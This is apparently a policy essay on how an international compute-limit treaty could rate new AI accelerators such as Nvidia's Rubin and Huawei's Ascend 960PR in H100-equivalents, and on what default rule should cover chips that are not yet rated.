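Nobody has published a reliable k for Rubin. This estimate uses an assumed value of 1.5 because Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year after inflation, and Rubin is about a year newer than Blackwell Ultra. That value falls between two earlier gains in Epoch AI's data. Blackwell Ultra gave 1.3 times as much TPP per dollar as Blackwell, and Blackwell gave nearly 1.8 times as much as the H100. With k at 1.5, Rubin accounts for about a quarter of the computing power Nvidia sold.

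A much higher k is possible but less likely. Epoch AI estimates that one Rubin can handle 2.2 times as much inference work (running finished models) as one Blackwell Ultra. If the two cost the same and TPP rose in proportion, k would be 2.2 and Rubin's share would be a third. Nvidia probably charges more for Rubin, which would lower k.

Rubin's share of the world's stock of AI computing power is much smaller than its share of Nvidia's sales. Chips shipped in the last three months make up about 21% of the stock, and Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Rubin, at a quarter of Nvidia's sales, is therefore about 3% of the stock (a quarter of 60% of 21%). If growth stayed on trend, the stock in late October was about 45 million H100-equivalents, which puts Rubin's share at roughly 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

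The share would rise quickly in the following months. By Epoch AI's estimates, Blackwell took 25% of spending on Nvidia's accelerators in its first quarter on sale and 60% in its second, while Blackwell Ultra went from 28% to 59%. If Rubin reached half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in January 2027, then under the same assumptions it would make up about 10% of the world's stock by the end of that quarter. Rubin may take longer, since Nvidia says sales of Blackwell Ultra are still growing. But if the office opened its file only at first shipment, extending the procedure from three months to six could triple the unrated computing power.

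### Who would own the unrated chips?

The upper bound is for the whole world, and a single owner can exceed it. OpenAI's computing power has grown around fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so at least three-quarters of it is less than a year old. If OpenAI bought mainly the newest chip models, a 12-month rating procedure that began when each model first shipped could leave most of its chips unrated, even if the world average stayed near 37%.

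The delay would also affect some states' totals more than others. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Most 950PRs are presumably in China, so an office that began a 12-month rating procedure when the chip was announced would have had more trouble adding up China's stock than the American one, even though the American stock is about seven times as large. Washington might suspect that China was using the delay to hide chips, and Beijing might complain that a procedure designed around Nvidia's schedule made China look evasive.

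The gap would also look larger if the treaty measured inference instead of TPP. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent works through a long task. In the standard case, the chip already holds 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. Memory size, memory speed and the links between chips all affect the result. On this index, a Blackwell Ultra does eight times the work of an H200. The world's capacity grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, so about 78% of that capacity was less than a year old, compared with 62% when measured by 8-bit speed.

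Epoch AI expects the growth in inference capacity to slow, because the step from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin is much smaller than the one from the H200 to Blackwell Ultra. The index is a calculation, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, Blackwell Ultra achieved only about half the predicted output. A treaty that used such an index would probably need to test each chip. That would lengthen the rating procedure for inference capacity, the measure on which new chips gain the most.

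## Can a chip be rated when it is announced?

Rating each chip on the day of its announcement would remove most of the unrated period. The calculation is a single multiplication, and makers usually publish the numbers months before they ship the chip. But the shipped chip may differ from the announced one. Since 2025, Huawei and Nvidia have kept some announced speeds and changed others, in one confirmed case by a factor of two.

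### The Ascend 960PR

Huawei first gave figures for its Ascend 960 in September 2025. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists 2 petaflops on 8-bit numbers and 4 petaflops on 4-bit numbers. Both speeds give the same TPP:

8-bit: 2,000 × 8 = 16,000

4-bit: 4,000 × 4 = 16,000

Dividing by the H100's 15,824 gives 1.01 H100-equivalents, and an office could have entered that value the same day.

A year later Huawei split the 960 into two chips and announced 8 petaflops of 4-bit speed for one of them, the 960PR:

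4-bit: 8,000 × 4 = 32,000

The 960PR is now worth 2.02 H100-equivalents, although its 8-bit speed is still 2 petaflops. Huawei does not plan to release the chip until the third quarter of 2027. A state planning to install 100,000 of them would have budgeted 101,000 H100-equivalents under the first figures and would need 202,000 under the second.

But the memory fell from 288 gigabytes to 192. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the memory limit would allow an unmonitored cluster of four original 960s or six 960PRs. The TPP limit would allow 15 original 960s or seven 960PRs. The memory limit is stricter in both cases, so the largest unmonitored cluster would have grown from four chips to six even though each chip's rating doubled.

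An office should also have asked Huawei how it reached 8 petaflops. Halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's speed, but it quadruples the 960PR's. Tom's Hardware thinks Huawei has probably reworked the chip's low-precision circuits. The 970 and 980 have about the same ratio, which supports this explanation. But the published table does not show whether the figure is dense. If Huawei included the speedup from skipping zeros, the dense speed might still be 4 petaflops and the rating 1.01.

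Huawei also revised its figures for the 970. In 2025 it promised 4 petaflops at 8 bits and 8 at 4 bits, which gives a TPP of 32,000 at either bit length. The 2026 figures are 3.6 and 14 petaflops. The chip's rating has therefore fallen from 2.02 H100-equivalents to 1.82 if it is based on 8-bit speed, but risen to 3.54 if it is based on 4-bit speed.

### Three ratings from one data sheet

For Rubin, the choice of line on the data sheet matters more than any revision. Nvidia lists 50 petaflops for inference and 35 for training, both in NVFP4, its 4-bit number format:

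Inference: 50,000 × 4 = 200,000, or 12.6 H100-equivalents

Training: 35,000 × 4 = 140,000, or 8.8 H100-equivalents

A cabinet of 72 Rubins would count as 910 H100s on the first figure and 637 on the second.

Part of the explanation may be what Nvidia calls "adaptive compression", a feature that speeds up 4-bit inference. If compression lets the chip skip some multiplications, the higher figure is not a dense speed and should not count toward TPP. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025) calls Rubin's 4-bit inference figure dense, but TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) and Lockwood's technical notes call it sparse.

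The 8-bit speed favours the lower rating. Nvidia gives an 8-bit speed of 700 exaflops (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops) for an installation of 40,000 Rubins, or 17.5 petaflops per chip. That makes the TPP 140,000, the same as the 4-bit training figure gives, so 8.8 is probably the right rating under the export formula. China would have a reason to argue for 12.6, though, because most Rubins will count against other countries' allowances.

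The same installation has 160 exaflops of 16-bit speed, or 4 petaflops per chip. That is 4.0 times the H100's 16-bit speed, a comparison that Scher and colleagues' draft also allows. Under the draft's computing limit of 16 H100s, an unmonitored cluster could therefore contain three Rubins if they were rated by the 16-bit figure, but only one if they were rated by either 4-bit figure. Testing can't determine which figure to use, because all three may be accurate. The treaty has to specify which one counts before the first chip arrives.

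### Rubin's speed held, but its memory changed

In March 2025 Nvidia promised 3.6 exaflops of 4-bit inference from a cabinet of 72 Rubin packages, or 50 petaflops per package. The final specifications still list 50 petaflops, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*. A provisional rating based on the announced figure would have needed no correction in about 20 months.

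A rating that included memory speed would have needed three revisions. TechRadar traces Nvidia's target for memory speed from 13 terabytes per second in March 2025 to 20.5 that September and 22 in January 2026, before Nvidia cut it to 19.2. Nvidia also lowered the speed of the links between chips from 3.6 terabytes per second to 3. It made both cuts by editing its product pages sometime between 1 and 11 September 2026, without a press release, and at least six weeks passed before anyone reported them. By then the first production chips had probably shipped. One table on Nvidia's site still showed the old values, so an official could have copied either the old or the new values from that site.

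The cuts went further on Nvidia's standard server board, which holds eight Rubins. Its dense 4-bit training speed fell from 280 petaflops to 270, which makes each chip worth 8.5 H100-equivalents instead of 8.8. Memory fell from 2.3 terabytes to 2, or from 288 gigabytes per chip to about 250. Under a rule that exempts changes below 5%, the difference in memory would require a new file, but the difference in speed would not. The Rubin on the server board would then be a separate model from the Rubin in the cabinet.

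### Rubin Ultra

Rubin Ultra may turn out to be half the chip that Nvidia announced. In March 2025 the company described a package with four compute dies, one terabyte of memory and 100 petaflops at 4-bit precision. That gives a TPP of 400,000, or 25.3 H100-equivalents, if the inference figure counts. A year later Nvidia presented the same design again and showed a tray of the chips on stage. Shilov noted in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* that a metal cover hid the dies and that it was unclear whether Nvidia had finished the design for manufacture.

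On 30 June 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relayed a claim by SemiAnalysis that Nvidia had dropped the four-die Rubin Ultra. The replacement has two dies, eight memory modules instead of 16, and about half the speed. SemiAnalysis blamed "manufacturing execution concerns", and Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* points to the difficulty of joining four large dies in one package. In August, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reported that Nvidia was also testing versions with much less memory, because memory makers might not be able to supply enough in 2027.

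Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied the change. In July it said the roadmap was "intact", but Tom's Hardware reads that as a promise to offer the listed products, which would also be consistent with a two-die Rubin Ultra. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) still described Rubin Ultra as a four-die chip. The two-die version seems more likely, because the reports give a plausible reason for the change and Nvidia has not corrected them in five months, but an office could not base a rating on that inference.

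The Rubin HPC's TPP cannot be calculated from what Nvidia has announced. Nvidia says the chip, which that November article introduces, will arrive in 2028 with more than 50,000 CUDA cores, its general-purpose calculating units. That is at least 1.7 times Rubin's 28,672, but AI work runs mostly on other circuits, and Nvidia has not given their speed.

### Chips that vanish and return

Rubin CPX, the long-input accelerator that Nvidia unveiled in September 2025 and left off its roadmap six months later, may come out after all. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) suggested that Groq chips might be replacing it. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, then said the company had postponed the idea rather than dropped it, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*. Wccftech expected something similar alongside Feynman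 in 2028. More recently, Schilling reported in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* that the CPX would come in early 2027, with faster and more expensive memory.

If that is right, an office that closed its file in March 2026 would have to reopen it, because the original rating would have the wrong memory figures. Letting the file lapse and asking Nvidia for new numbers would take less work.

The Groq 3 LPU, listed as the LP30 on Nvidia's roadmap, had a much shorter gap between announcement and planned release. According to *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* (Peddie, 2026), Nvidia finished buying Groq's technology in December 2025, unveiled the chip on 16 March 2026 and planned to ship it in the third quarter. That schedule gives three and a half to six and a half months' notice.

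Announcements of whole systems are less useful for rating than announcements of chips. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD would come to about 4,140 H100-equivalents at its advertised maximum of 8,192 accelerators, but the version Huawei exhibited had 1,024 and comes to about 518. The figures for the 950DT chip had not changed, so a register that multiplied the number of installed chips by the chip's rating would have been correct for either machine. A register that listed "one Atlas 950" at the advertised maximum would have overstated the exhibited version by a factor of eight.

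### How far the first figures held

The table compares each maker's first published speeds with its latest ones, in H100-equivalents. The middle column uses the highest TPP at any bit length, assuming the published speeds are dense. For Rubin and Rubin Ultra, it uses the inference figures because Nvidia did not give a 4-bit training figure in March 2025.

| Chip | Highest TPP, first → latest | 8-bit TPP, first → latest |
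|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| Ascend 960DT | 1.01 → 1.01 | 1.01 → 1.01 |
| Ascend 960PR | 1.01 → 2.02 | 1.01 → 1.01 |
| Ascend 970 | 2.02 → 3.54 | 2.02 → 1.82 |
| Rubin | 12.6 → 12.6 | 8.4 → 8.8 |
| Rubin Ultra | 25.3 → about 12.6 (unconfirmed) | 17.6 → about 8.8 (unconfirmed) |

Four of the seven chips kept their highest TPP, including all three that have shipped (the 950PR, the 950DT and Rubin), if the small cut on Nvidia's server board is disregarded. The revisions came at least six months before release: nine months or more for the 960PR, over a year for the 970, and six to 18 months for Rubin Ultra if the June report is true. Seven chips from two companies are a small sample, but they suggest that a rating computed a few months before shipment will usually be right, while one computed two years ahead will often be wrong.

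The 8-bit column is steadier for Huawei's chips, and a treaty that counted only 8-bit speed would have avoided the argument over Rubin's two 4-bit figures. But it would ignore the fastest arithmetic on chips that makers now design around 4-bit work, and makers could keep adding 4-bit speed without using up anyone's allowance.

### How MLPerf handles unreleased systems

The AI industry already publishes test results for hardware that is not yet on sale. MLPerf is a set of speed tests managed by MLCommons, a consortium that includes most large chip makers. Some tests measure how long a system takes to train a given model, and others measure how many requests it can answer per second. Companies run the tests on their own machines and submit their results and code. The other companies in the round review these submissions, and MLCommons usually publishes the results a little over a month after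 the submission deadline. Training and inference each have about two rounds a year, so a company that misses a round waits roughly six months for the next.

Each entry is labeled by availability. "Available" means that customers can buy or rent the system, "Preview" means that it will soon be on sale, and a separate label covers research and internal machines. Recent versions of the rules require the company to enter a Preview system again as Available by the first round at least 140 days later. The second result must match or beat the first, allowing for random variation, or MLCommons marks the Preview result invalid. Nvidia submitted its first Blackwell results as Preview in August 2024, several months before the chips reached customers in quantity.

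A rating office could copy this combination of an early number, a fixed date for checking it and a penalty for missing the date, but it would also have to check for chips that run faster than their provisional rating. MLPerf guards against companies that exaggerate, since a fast result helps sales, and it accepts a production system that runs faster than its preview. Under a compute treaty, underrating a chip is the more damaging error, because too little is then counted against its owners' allowance.

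MLPerf results also show why early speed tests are a poor basis for a permanent rating. In March 2024 Nvidia reported that new software had nearly tripled the H100's inference speed on GPT-J, a small language model, within six months. Training speed improved less. In June 2024, 512 H100s trained a version of GPT-3 27% faster than the same number of H100s had a year earlier.

Suppose an office tested a new chip in its first month, found it three times as fast as an H100, and rated it at 3.0. If software then tripled the new chip's speed while the H100, whose software was already mature, gained 20%, the same test would give 7.5. The office would have to repeat the test every round, and each result would change every owner's total. TPP avoids this because it is based on a chip's theoretical peak, which software can't raise unless it changes the clock speed or unlocks circuits.

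The production test should therefore check the declared peak without changing the basis of the rating. In *Another Giant Leap: The Rubin CPX Specialized Accelerator & Rack*, SemiAnalysis expected the CPX to have great difficulty sustaining anything close to its peak on about 800 watts. If a laboratory ran the chip at full load for an hour, the result would depend as much on the cooling and power supply as on the chip. The laboratory could instead run the chip at a low clock speed, measure how many operations it completes per cycle, and multiply by the highest clock speed the firmware allows.

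### From declaration to final rating

The procedure below combines these elements. Its deadlines are illustrative, and they are short enough for every chip in the two makers' recent record.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The maker's state | 14 days after the first public figures, and at least 90 days before the first production shipment |
| Provisional rating | Rating office | 30 days after the declaration |
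| Confirmation or revision | The maker's state | 30 days before the first production shipment |
| Test on production chips | Rating office | 180 days after the first production shipment |
| Final rating | Rating office | On completion of the test, with effect from the first production shipment |

A government makes the declaration because the parties to the treaty are states, not companies. The United States would declare Nvidia's chips, wherever they were made, and China would declare Huawei's. The form would include the dense speed at each bit length, the amount and speed of the memory, the speed of the links between chips, and the highest clock speed. It would also include the maker's explanation of any figure that relied on compression or skipped zeros. This information would have settled the questions about the 960PR and Rubin at the start.

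Thirty days is longer than a multiplication takes, but it gives the office time to ask questions and other states time to comment. Their objections should not suspend the rating, just as an appeal does not suspend a listing under the 1961 drug convention. The Groq 3 LPU was announced at least 107 days before the quarter in which it was due to ship, so it would have had a provisional rating about two months before it shipped.

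The provisional rating would expire 180 days after the first production shipment, or twelve months after the latest declaration if the chip had not shipped by then. The second limit deals with chips that change or disappear. The CPX's rating would have lapsed in September 2026 unless the United States had renewed it. Rubin Ultra's would lapse in March 2027, a year after Nvidia last described the chip, and to renew it the United States would have to state how many dies the chip has. Requiring changes to be reported within 14 days would provide the die count sooner, and would also have revealed Nvidia's quiet change to Rubin's memory speed.

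The office would choose the test chips itself from those already installed or in transit, because a maker could send specially prepared samples. Two laboratories, each acceptable to one side, could test chips from the same batch. The 180 days are mainly for shipping, sampling and disagreements.

Every register entry since the first production shipment would then be recalculated with the final rating. Suppose the office had missed Huawei's revision and still rated the 960PR at 1.01. A state with an allowance of one million H100-equivalents already has 880,000 of them in older chips and adds 100,000 960PRs, which brings its recorded total to 981,000. When the test raises the rating to 2.02, the total becomes 1,082,000, and the state has been over its limit since the chips arrived. To get back under the limit, it would have to switch off about 41,000 of the new chips.

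If a corrected rating puts a state over its limit, whether that counts as a violation should depend on who made the error. A state that bought foreign chips and relied on the official rating has done nothing wrong and needs time to adjust. A state whose own declaration was false is responsible for the excess from the first day. If a state's chips proved slower than declared, their rating would be corrected downward and the state would get part of its allowance back, but it could not make up for the months when that allowance was unavailable.

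The recorded world total would still be fairly accurate while new chips had provisional ratings. In the sales data for September 2025, models first shipped within the previous six months made up 13% of the installed stock. If all of them had been provisionally rated at half their true value, the recorded total would have been 6.5% too low. The error could be much larger for a single state with mostly new chips.

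### Would makers understate their chips?

A government that wants more computing power has a reason to declare its chips slower than they are. A correction backdated to the first shipment would eventually remove the gain from the records, but the government could still use the extra computing power for up to 180 days. That is long enough to train a large model, and correcting the rating would not undo the training.

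Customers make this kind of cheating harder. A company that reports 4 petaflops to the treaty office still has to advertise 8 to buyers if it wants them to pay for 8, and the office can read the same brochures. The office can often test the chip as well. Rubin cabinets are already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), and Huawei now rents Ascend 950 clusters to customers abroad. An inspector could rent one of these systems for an hour and measure a minimum speed without waiting for the formal sample.

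The check is weaker when a maker sells mainly to its own government or to a few companies that keep its secrets. It also fails if the maker ships chips with a firmware limit and later lifts it for favoured customers, because testing at the highest clock speed the firmware allows would not reveal a setting the maker has yet to release. The treaty would then need a right to retest chips in use, and a rule that a hidden setting counts from the first shipment even if nobody used it.

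### Commercial secrets

Nvidia and Huawei already publish most of what the office needs, often a year or more ahead, because their customers have to plan buildings and power supplies around the chips. The form would not ask about manufacturing yields, prices or circuit designs. The difficulty is with late changes and with products like the Groq 3 LPU, which a maker prefers to keep quiet until a few months before they ship. Nvidia presumably had commercial reasons for not advertising its memory cuts while AMD was comparing its new system with Rubin. A declaration sent to an office with both American and Chinese staff might reach competitors quickly.

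The maker could commit to its figures without revealing them. It would put them in a document with a long random number, run the document through a standard mathematical function, and send the office only the resulting short code. Nobody can work backward from the code to the figures, and the random number prevents rivals from finding them by trying likely values. When the maker reveals the document, the office can detect any change because the code would be different. The office could not compute a rating until then, but the calculation is quick, so the treaty could let the figures stay secret until 30 days before shipment. That gives other states less time to object, which is acceptable if makers would otherwise refuse to declare early.

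### Chips that nobody announces

A company that builds accelerators for its own use does not need to describe them publicly, but the largest such companies have done so. Google rents out its accelerators and sells systems built around them, so it has to tell customers what the chips can do. Observer notes that Microsoft has also designed its own AI processor. A chip used only for a company's internal work may never have a public data sheet, and a military chip almost certainly won't.

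The duty to declare falls on the state, so it could also cover in-house chips. The clock would start 90 days before the first installation instead of at an announcement, and the declaration could stay confidential within the rating office. This should be enough for a company that wants to keep operating legally. Without the check that brochures and paying customers provide, the office would need to test these chips sooner and in larger samples.

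Military chips are much harder to rate, because a state might accept a limit on its total computing power but still refuse to let a foreign laboratory handle an accelerator from a weapons programme. It could offer to declare the chip's TPP without a test, though other states would accept that only if they trusted the declaration. It could also offer to count each chip at an agreed high value in exchange for keeping the design secret, which would at least prevent secrecy from lowering the count.

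If a state hides a chip altogether, no rating procedure will help. Inspectors would have to find the chip through factory records, electricity use or intelligence, and the treaty's default rule would then set its value until a test was possible. Few factories can make advanced accelerators, so a large production run would be hard to conceal, but a small one might escape notice for years.

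## What should apply to a chip that has no rating yet?

Even a fast rating office will sometimes face unrated chips, because a government may declare a chip late or not at all, or a provisional rating may expire before anyone tests the chip. A treaty needs a default rule for these cases. The rule also affects how long a chip stays unrated, because a government that benefits from the default has a reason to delay the rating.

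The treaty could leave an unrated chip out of the count, count it as if it were its predecessor, or count it at a deliberately high value. It could also ban anyone from operating the chip, or include a formula that rates it automatically.

### One cluster under five rules

Suppose a company has just installed 50,000 Rubins in the United States. They fill about 700 of Nvidia's cabinets and need 125 megawatts, based on the 40,000 chips per 100 megawatts that Nvidia gives for its own site design. Suppose also that the country has an allowance of one million H100-equivalents, of which older chips already use 500,000 (both figures are invented).

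Nvidia's data sheet now labels Rubin's 50-petaflop speed as sparse and its 35-petaflop speed as dense, which supports a rating of 8.8. The cluster's correct total is therefore about 442,000 H100-equivalents.

Rubin's predecessor is Blackwell Ultra. For a cabinet of 72 chips, Nvidia's data sheet gives two speeds on 4-bit numbers, 1,440 and 1,080 petaflops. The lower one is 15 petaflops per chip, which matches the dense speed that Wccftech lists and confirms the rating of 3.8 H100-equivalents. Under the predecessor rule, the cluster of 50,000 chips would therefore count as about 190,000 H100-equivalents. An official who used the data sheet's 8-bit speed instead could overstate the rating. That speed is 720 petaflops per cabinet, or 10 per chip, but Wccftech lists 10 as the sparse speed and 5 as the dense one. Treating 10 as dense would raise the cluster's total to 253,000.

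The treaty could base the high value on the fastest speed the maker advertises, even if that figure assumes sparsity. Rubin's advertised 50 petaflops would give it a TPP of 200,000, or 12.6 H100-equivalents.

| Default rule | Value per chip | Cluster total | National total | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0 | 0 | 500,000 | Maker's state |
| Counted as predecessor | 3.8 | 190,000 | 690,000 | Maker's state |
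| Counted high until tested | 12.6 | 632,000 | 1,132,000 | Rival |
| Not operated until rated | None | 0 in use | 500,000 | Rival |
| Rated by formula | 8.8 | 442,000 | 942,000 | Nobody, if the declaration is honest |

The table assumes that chips stay in the country whose company designed them, but many will not. Nvidia says it is working with Noetra on a Japanese site with 27,500 Rubins, or about 243,000 H100-equivalents. The high default would count an extra 104,000 against Japan, which would have to wait for other governments to settle the rating. A treaty could protect buyers by letting any state that owns a chip send samples to the office.

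### Counting the chip as zero or as its predecessor

If unrated chips don't count toward the limit, the United States appears to have room for another 500,000 H100-equivalents when it really has room for 58,000. It could install any number of Rubins until the rating arrived. China would want the rating quickly but could do little to speed it up, because the United States has the specifications and the chips. The United States could delay the rating without casting a vote, by declaring the chip late, sending samples slowly and taking weeks to answer each question.

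Backdating the final rating would not undo the use of the chips in the meantime. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and the rule would increase that suspicion by creating a legal way to leave 442,000 H100-equivalents out of the count.

Counting a chip as its predecessor makes the gap smaller, but the maker's state still gains from delay. The share of computing power that officials miss is:

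share missed = 1 − predecessor's rating ÷ new chip's rating

This comes to 33% for Blackwell Ultra (with Blackwell as its predecessor), 57% for Rubin, and 75% for the Ascend 960PR (with the 950PR as its predecessor). The rule therefore works worst for the chips that improve most. With 500,000 H100-equivalents of spare allowance, the United States could install about 132,000 Rubins if each counted at Blackwell Ultra's value. Its true total would then be 1.67 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds over the limit.

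Governments could also argue over which chip is the predecessor. Nvidia's Rubin page makes most of its comparisons with the original Blackwell, whose lower rating would reduce the cluster's total to 126,000. A new company has no predecessor to use. The rule is reasonable for a small update, such as one with the same speed and slightly more memory, but not for a new generation.

### Counting the chip high until someone tests it

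At 12.6 H100-equivalents per chip, the national total is 132,000 over the allowance. To comply, the United States would have to switch off about 10,400 of the new Rubins, even though it is within its limit at the correct rating. The United States would therefore have a strong reason to send the declaration and samples early, and China would have a reason to prolong the test.

American drug law uses a similar default for dangerous new drugs. Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can temporarily place a drug in Schedule I, the strictest category, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General must give 30 days' notice but needs to consider only three of the eight factors in an ordinary review, which cover actual abuse and the risk to public health. Courts cannot review the order. It expires after two years, but the Attorney General can extend it by up to a year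 while the permanent procedure is under way. Congress doubled both periods in 2012, which suggests that the earlier maximum of 18 months was too short.

Those periods would be far too long for accelerators, which need a limit measured in months. Rubin shipped in August 2026, so a three-year default could last until August 2029, by which time Nvidia plans to have released Feynman.

The UN drug conventions also allow control before a final decision, as UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020) explains. Under the 1961 convention, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can order all parties to apply Schedule I controls to a new substance during its review. The order has no fixed expiry date and lasts until the Commission makes its final decision. That decision needs only a simple majority of the members voting, so one hostile state cannot prolong the provisional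 controls by itself. Under the 1971 convention, governments must consider provisional controls for the most dangerous substances, but the Commission cannot order them.

Neither convention controls a new drug provisionally until a government or the Commission acts. A compute treaty should instead apply the high value automatically from the first production shipment. Governments would need to prepare their own laws in advance. The Australian Government's *Narcotic Drugs Act 1967* (1967) does this for drugs by allowing the government to make regulations when the Commission orders provisional control. In the United States, if the permanent procedure would miss the deadline in the 1971 convention, the Attorney General must issue a temporary order controlling the drug under one of the two mildest schedules.

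The main objection to a high default is that a government could use it to burden a rival's industry. In this example, the excess charge is 190,000 H100-equivalents, equal to the charge for 21,400 correctly rated Rubins. A buyer with little allowance left might choose another maker's chip because it already has a rating. China could encourage this by disputing samples or asking for repeated tests to delay the new chip's rating.

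A short time limit would remove most of that advantage. The high value could end 90 days after the office receives a complete declaration and test chips. American law sets a comparable deadline for newly approved medicines that need control, requiring the Attorney General to issue a rule within 90 days of receiving the health department's recommendation or notice of the drug's approval, whichever is later. The rule takes effect immediately, and people can object afterwards.

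When the high value ends, the chip should count at the value computed from its declared speed. If it counted as zero, the maker's state would have a reason to let the time run out. The time limit should also pause whenever that state owes the office information. China could still keep a US chip at the high value for 90 days, but Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and would soon need the same office to rate it. The United States could then retaliate, though with less effect, since 50,000 960DTs come to only about 51,000 H100-equivalents.

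An undeclared chip may have no advertised speed, so the treaty could assign it four times the rating of the maker's highest-rated chip. Four is the largest factor between generations on the Nvidia and Huawei roadmaps (from Huawei's 950PR to its 960PR). If the maker has no rated chips, the treaty could apply the same factor to the highest-rated chip from any company.

### Keeping the chip switched off

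Car makers already work under a rule like this. Before they can sell a new model in Europe, an approval authority has to check that the type meets the technical requirements. The EU vehicle regulation (European Union, 2018) requires member states to allow only complying vehicles to enter the market, be registered or go into service. It also forbids them to obstruct complying vehicles, with exceptions such as those that present a serious risk.

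A ban on operating unrated accelerators would give their makers an even stronger reason to cooperate than assigning a high value would. If the 50,000 Rubins cost $3 billion and the owner expects to use them for four years, each idle month would waste about $62 million, before counting lost sales. Inspectors could verify the ban fairly easily at this size, since it is hard to run a 125-megawatt cluster without the power draw showing on the meter.

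Sport bans some drugs that nobody has listed. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) revises its Prohibited List every year after consultation, according to the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List*. A chemist could produce a new drug between revisions, so in 2011 WADA added a category called S0. It bans, at all times, any drug that the rest of the List does not address and that no government health authority has approved for treating people, as the International Cricket Council's *S0. Non-Approved Substances* explains. The German Sport University Cologne's *Non-approved substances* points out that this avoids any argument about whether a new drug improves performance.

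A treaty could forbid the use of an unrated chip without anyone having to prove that the chip is powerful. Similarly, the World Anti-Doping Agency's Prohibited List can ban a peptide without naming it, as New Zealand's Sport Integrity Commission reminds athletes.

A drug is no longer banned under S0 once any one government's health authority approves it, although WADA can still ban it under another heading. Rival teams have no say in that approval. S0 is a small burden for most athletes because they can usually take an approved medicine instead, but the owner of 50,000 idle Rubin chips has no such substitute.

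The objection to a ban is that it gives the rating body a veto over a country's chip industry. If ratings needed approval from a council where both governments have a veto, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, China could keep every new Nvidia chip switched off by withholding its vote, and the United States could do the same to Huawei. In the example, blocking the rating would take 442,000 H100-equivalents out of use, while the high default would result in an excess charge of 190,000.

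A treaty could move the decision from the council to a rating office that must work independently and impartially, as European approval authorities do. The office's approval should follow automatically after a deadline unless a laboratory has found a false declaration. Two governments could still fight over who runs the office, but only once instead of for every chip.

The treaty could also let some of the chips run during the test. The vehicle regulation, in a chapter called *New Technologies or New Concepts*, allows provisional approval of technology that does not fit its ordinary requirements. A national authority may approve such a vehicle for its own territory while the European Commission decides, and other countries may accept that approval in writing. The Commission has no deadline. If it refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later, but manufacturers can still sell vehicles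 built before then in the countries that accepted them. If it agrees, it can limit the number of vehicles.

The limit on numbers would work for accelerators. For example, if the treaty allowed 5,000 unrated Rubins to run, the owner could start work with 44,000 H100-equivalents while another 45,000 chips awaited a rating. The exception for vehicles already built would be a poor fit, because a state could install as many chips as possible before a refusal and then keep using them all.

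### Letting a formula rate the chip

If the treaty includes a formula, an honestly declared Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents as soon as it ships. The national total is 942,000 from the first day, and neither government can change it by delaying a decision.

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains such a formula, and so does *Article II* of a draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two use the same calculation but slightly different values for the H100, 15,824 and 15,840. The difference changes the total for 50,000 Rubins by about 450 H100-equivalents, or 0.1%, which would not matter as long as every party used the same number.

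American export licensing already works without an office rating the chips first. Under the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, applicants add up the TPP of their chips and enter the total on the form.

The U.S. rules on anabolic steroids are a partial precedent. The U.S. Code defines these drugs as a class and also names many of them. If a new drug meets the criteria but is not on the list, the Attorney General can add it by a temporary order after 30 days' notice. The order lasts up to 24 months and can be extended by six more while the permanent procedure continues. Because an official still has to act, coverage is somewhat less automatic than it would be for a new chip under a formula. The Novichok families in the Chemical Weapons Convention are a closer precedent, because they cover new chemicals without a separate decision on each one.

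A state could still gain from delay under a formula. If the United States declared a Rubin at half its actual speed, the cluster would count as only 221,000 H100-equivalents, and the United States would benefit until the chip was tested. The formula value should therefore apply only if the state supplies test chips on time. If it misses the deadline, the high value should apply instead.

The treaty also has to specify which chips the formula covers. *Article II* leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex and says the term may include hardware designed for another purpose that works well for AI. Companies could spend months arguing that a graphics card or a scientific processor falls outside the definition. Covering every chip above a certain TPP, whatever its maker calls it, would avoid most of these arguments.

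### Can makers design around the formula?

Chipmakers can design around a formula, as Nvidia did with the H20 under the American export rules. Formulas also become outdated even when nobody is trying to evade them. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS partly because that measure could not properly distinguish ordinary computers from specialised vector machines. An abstract in LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this the "governance misspecification problem", in which a rule relies on a stand-in for what lawmakers care about and the stand-in later stops working.

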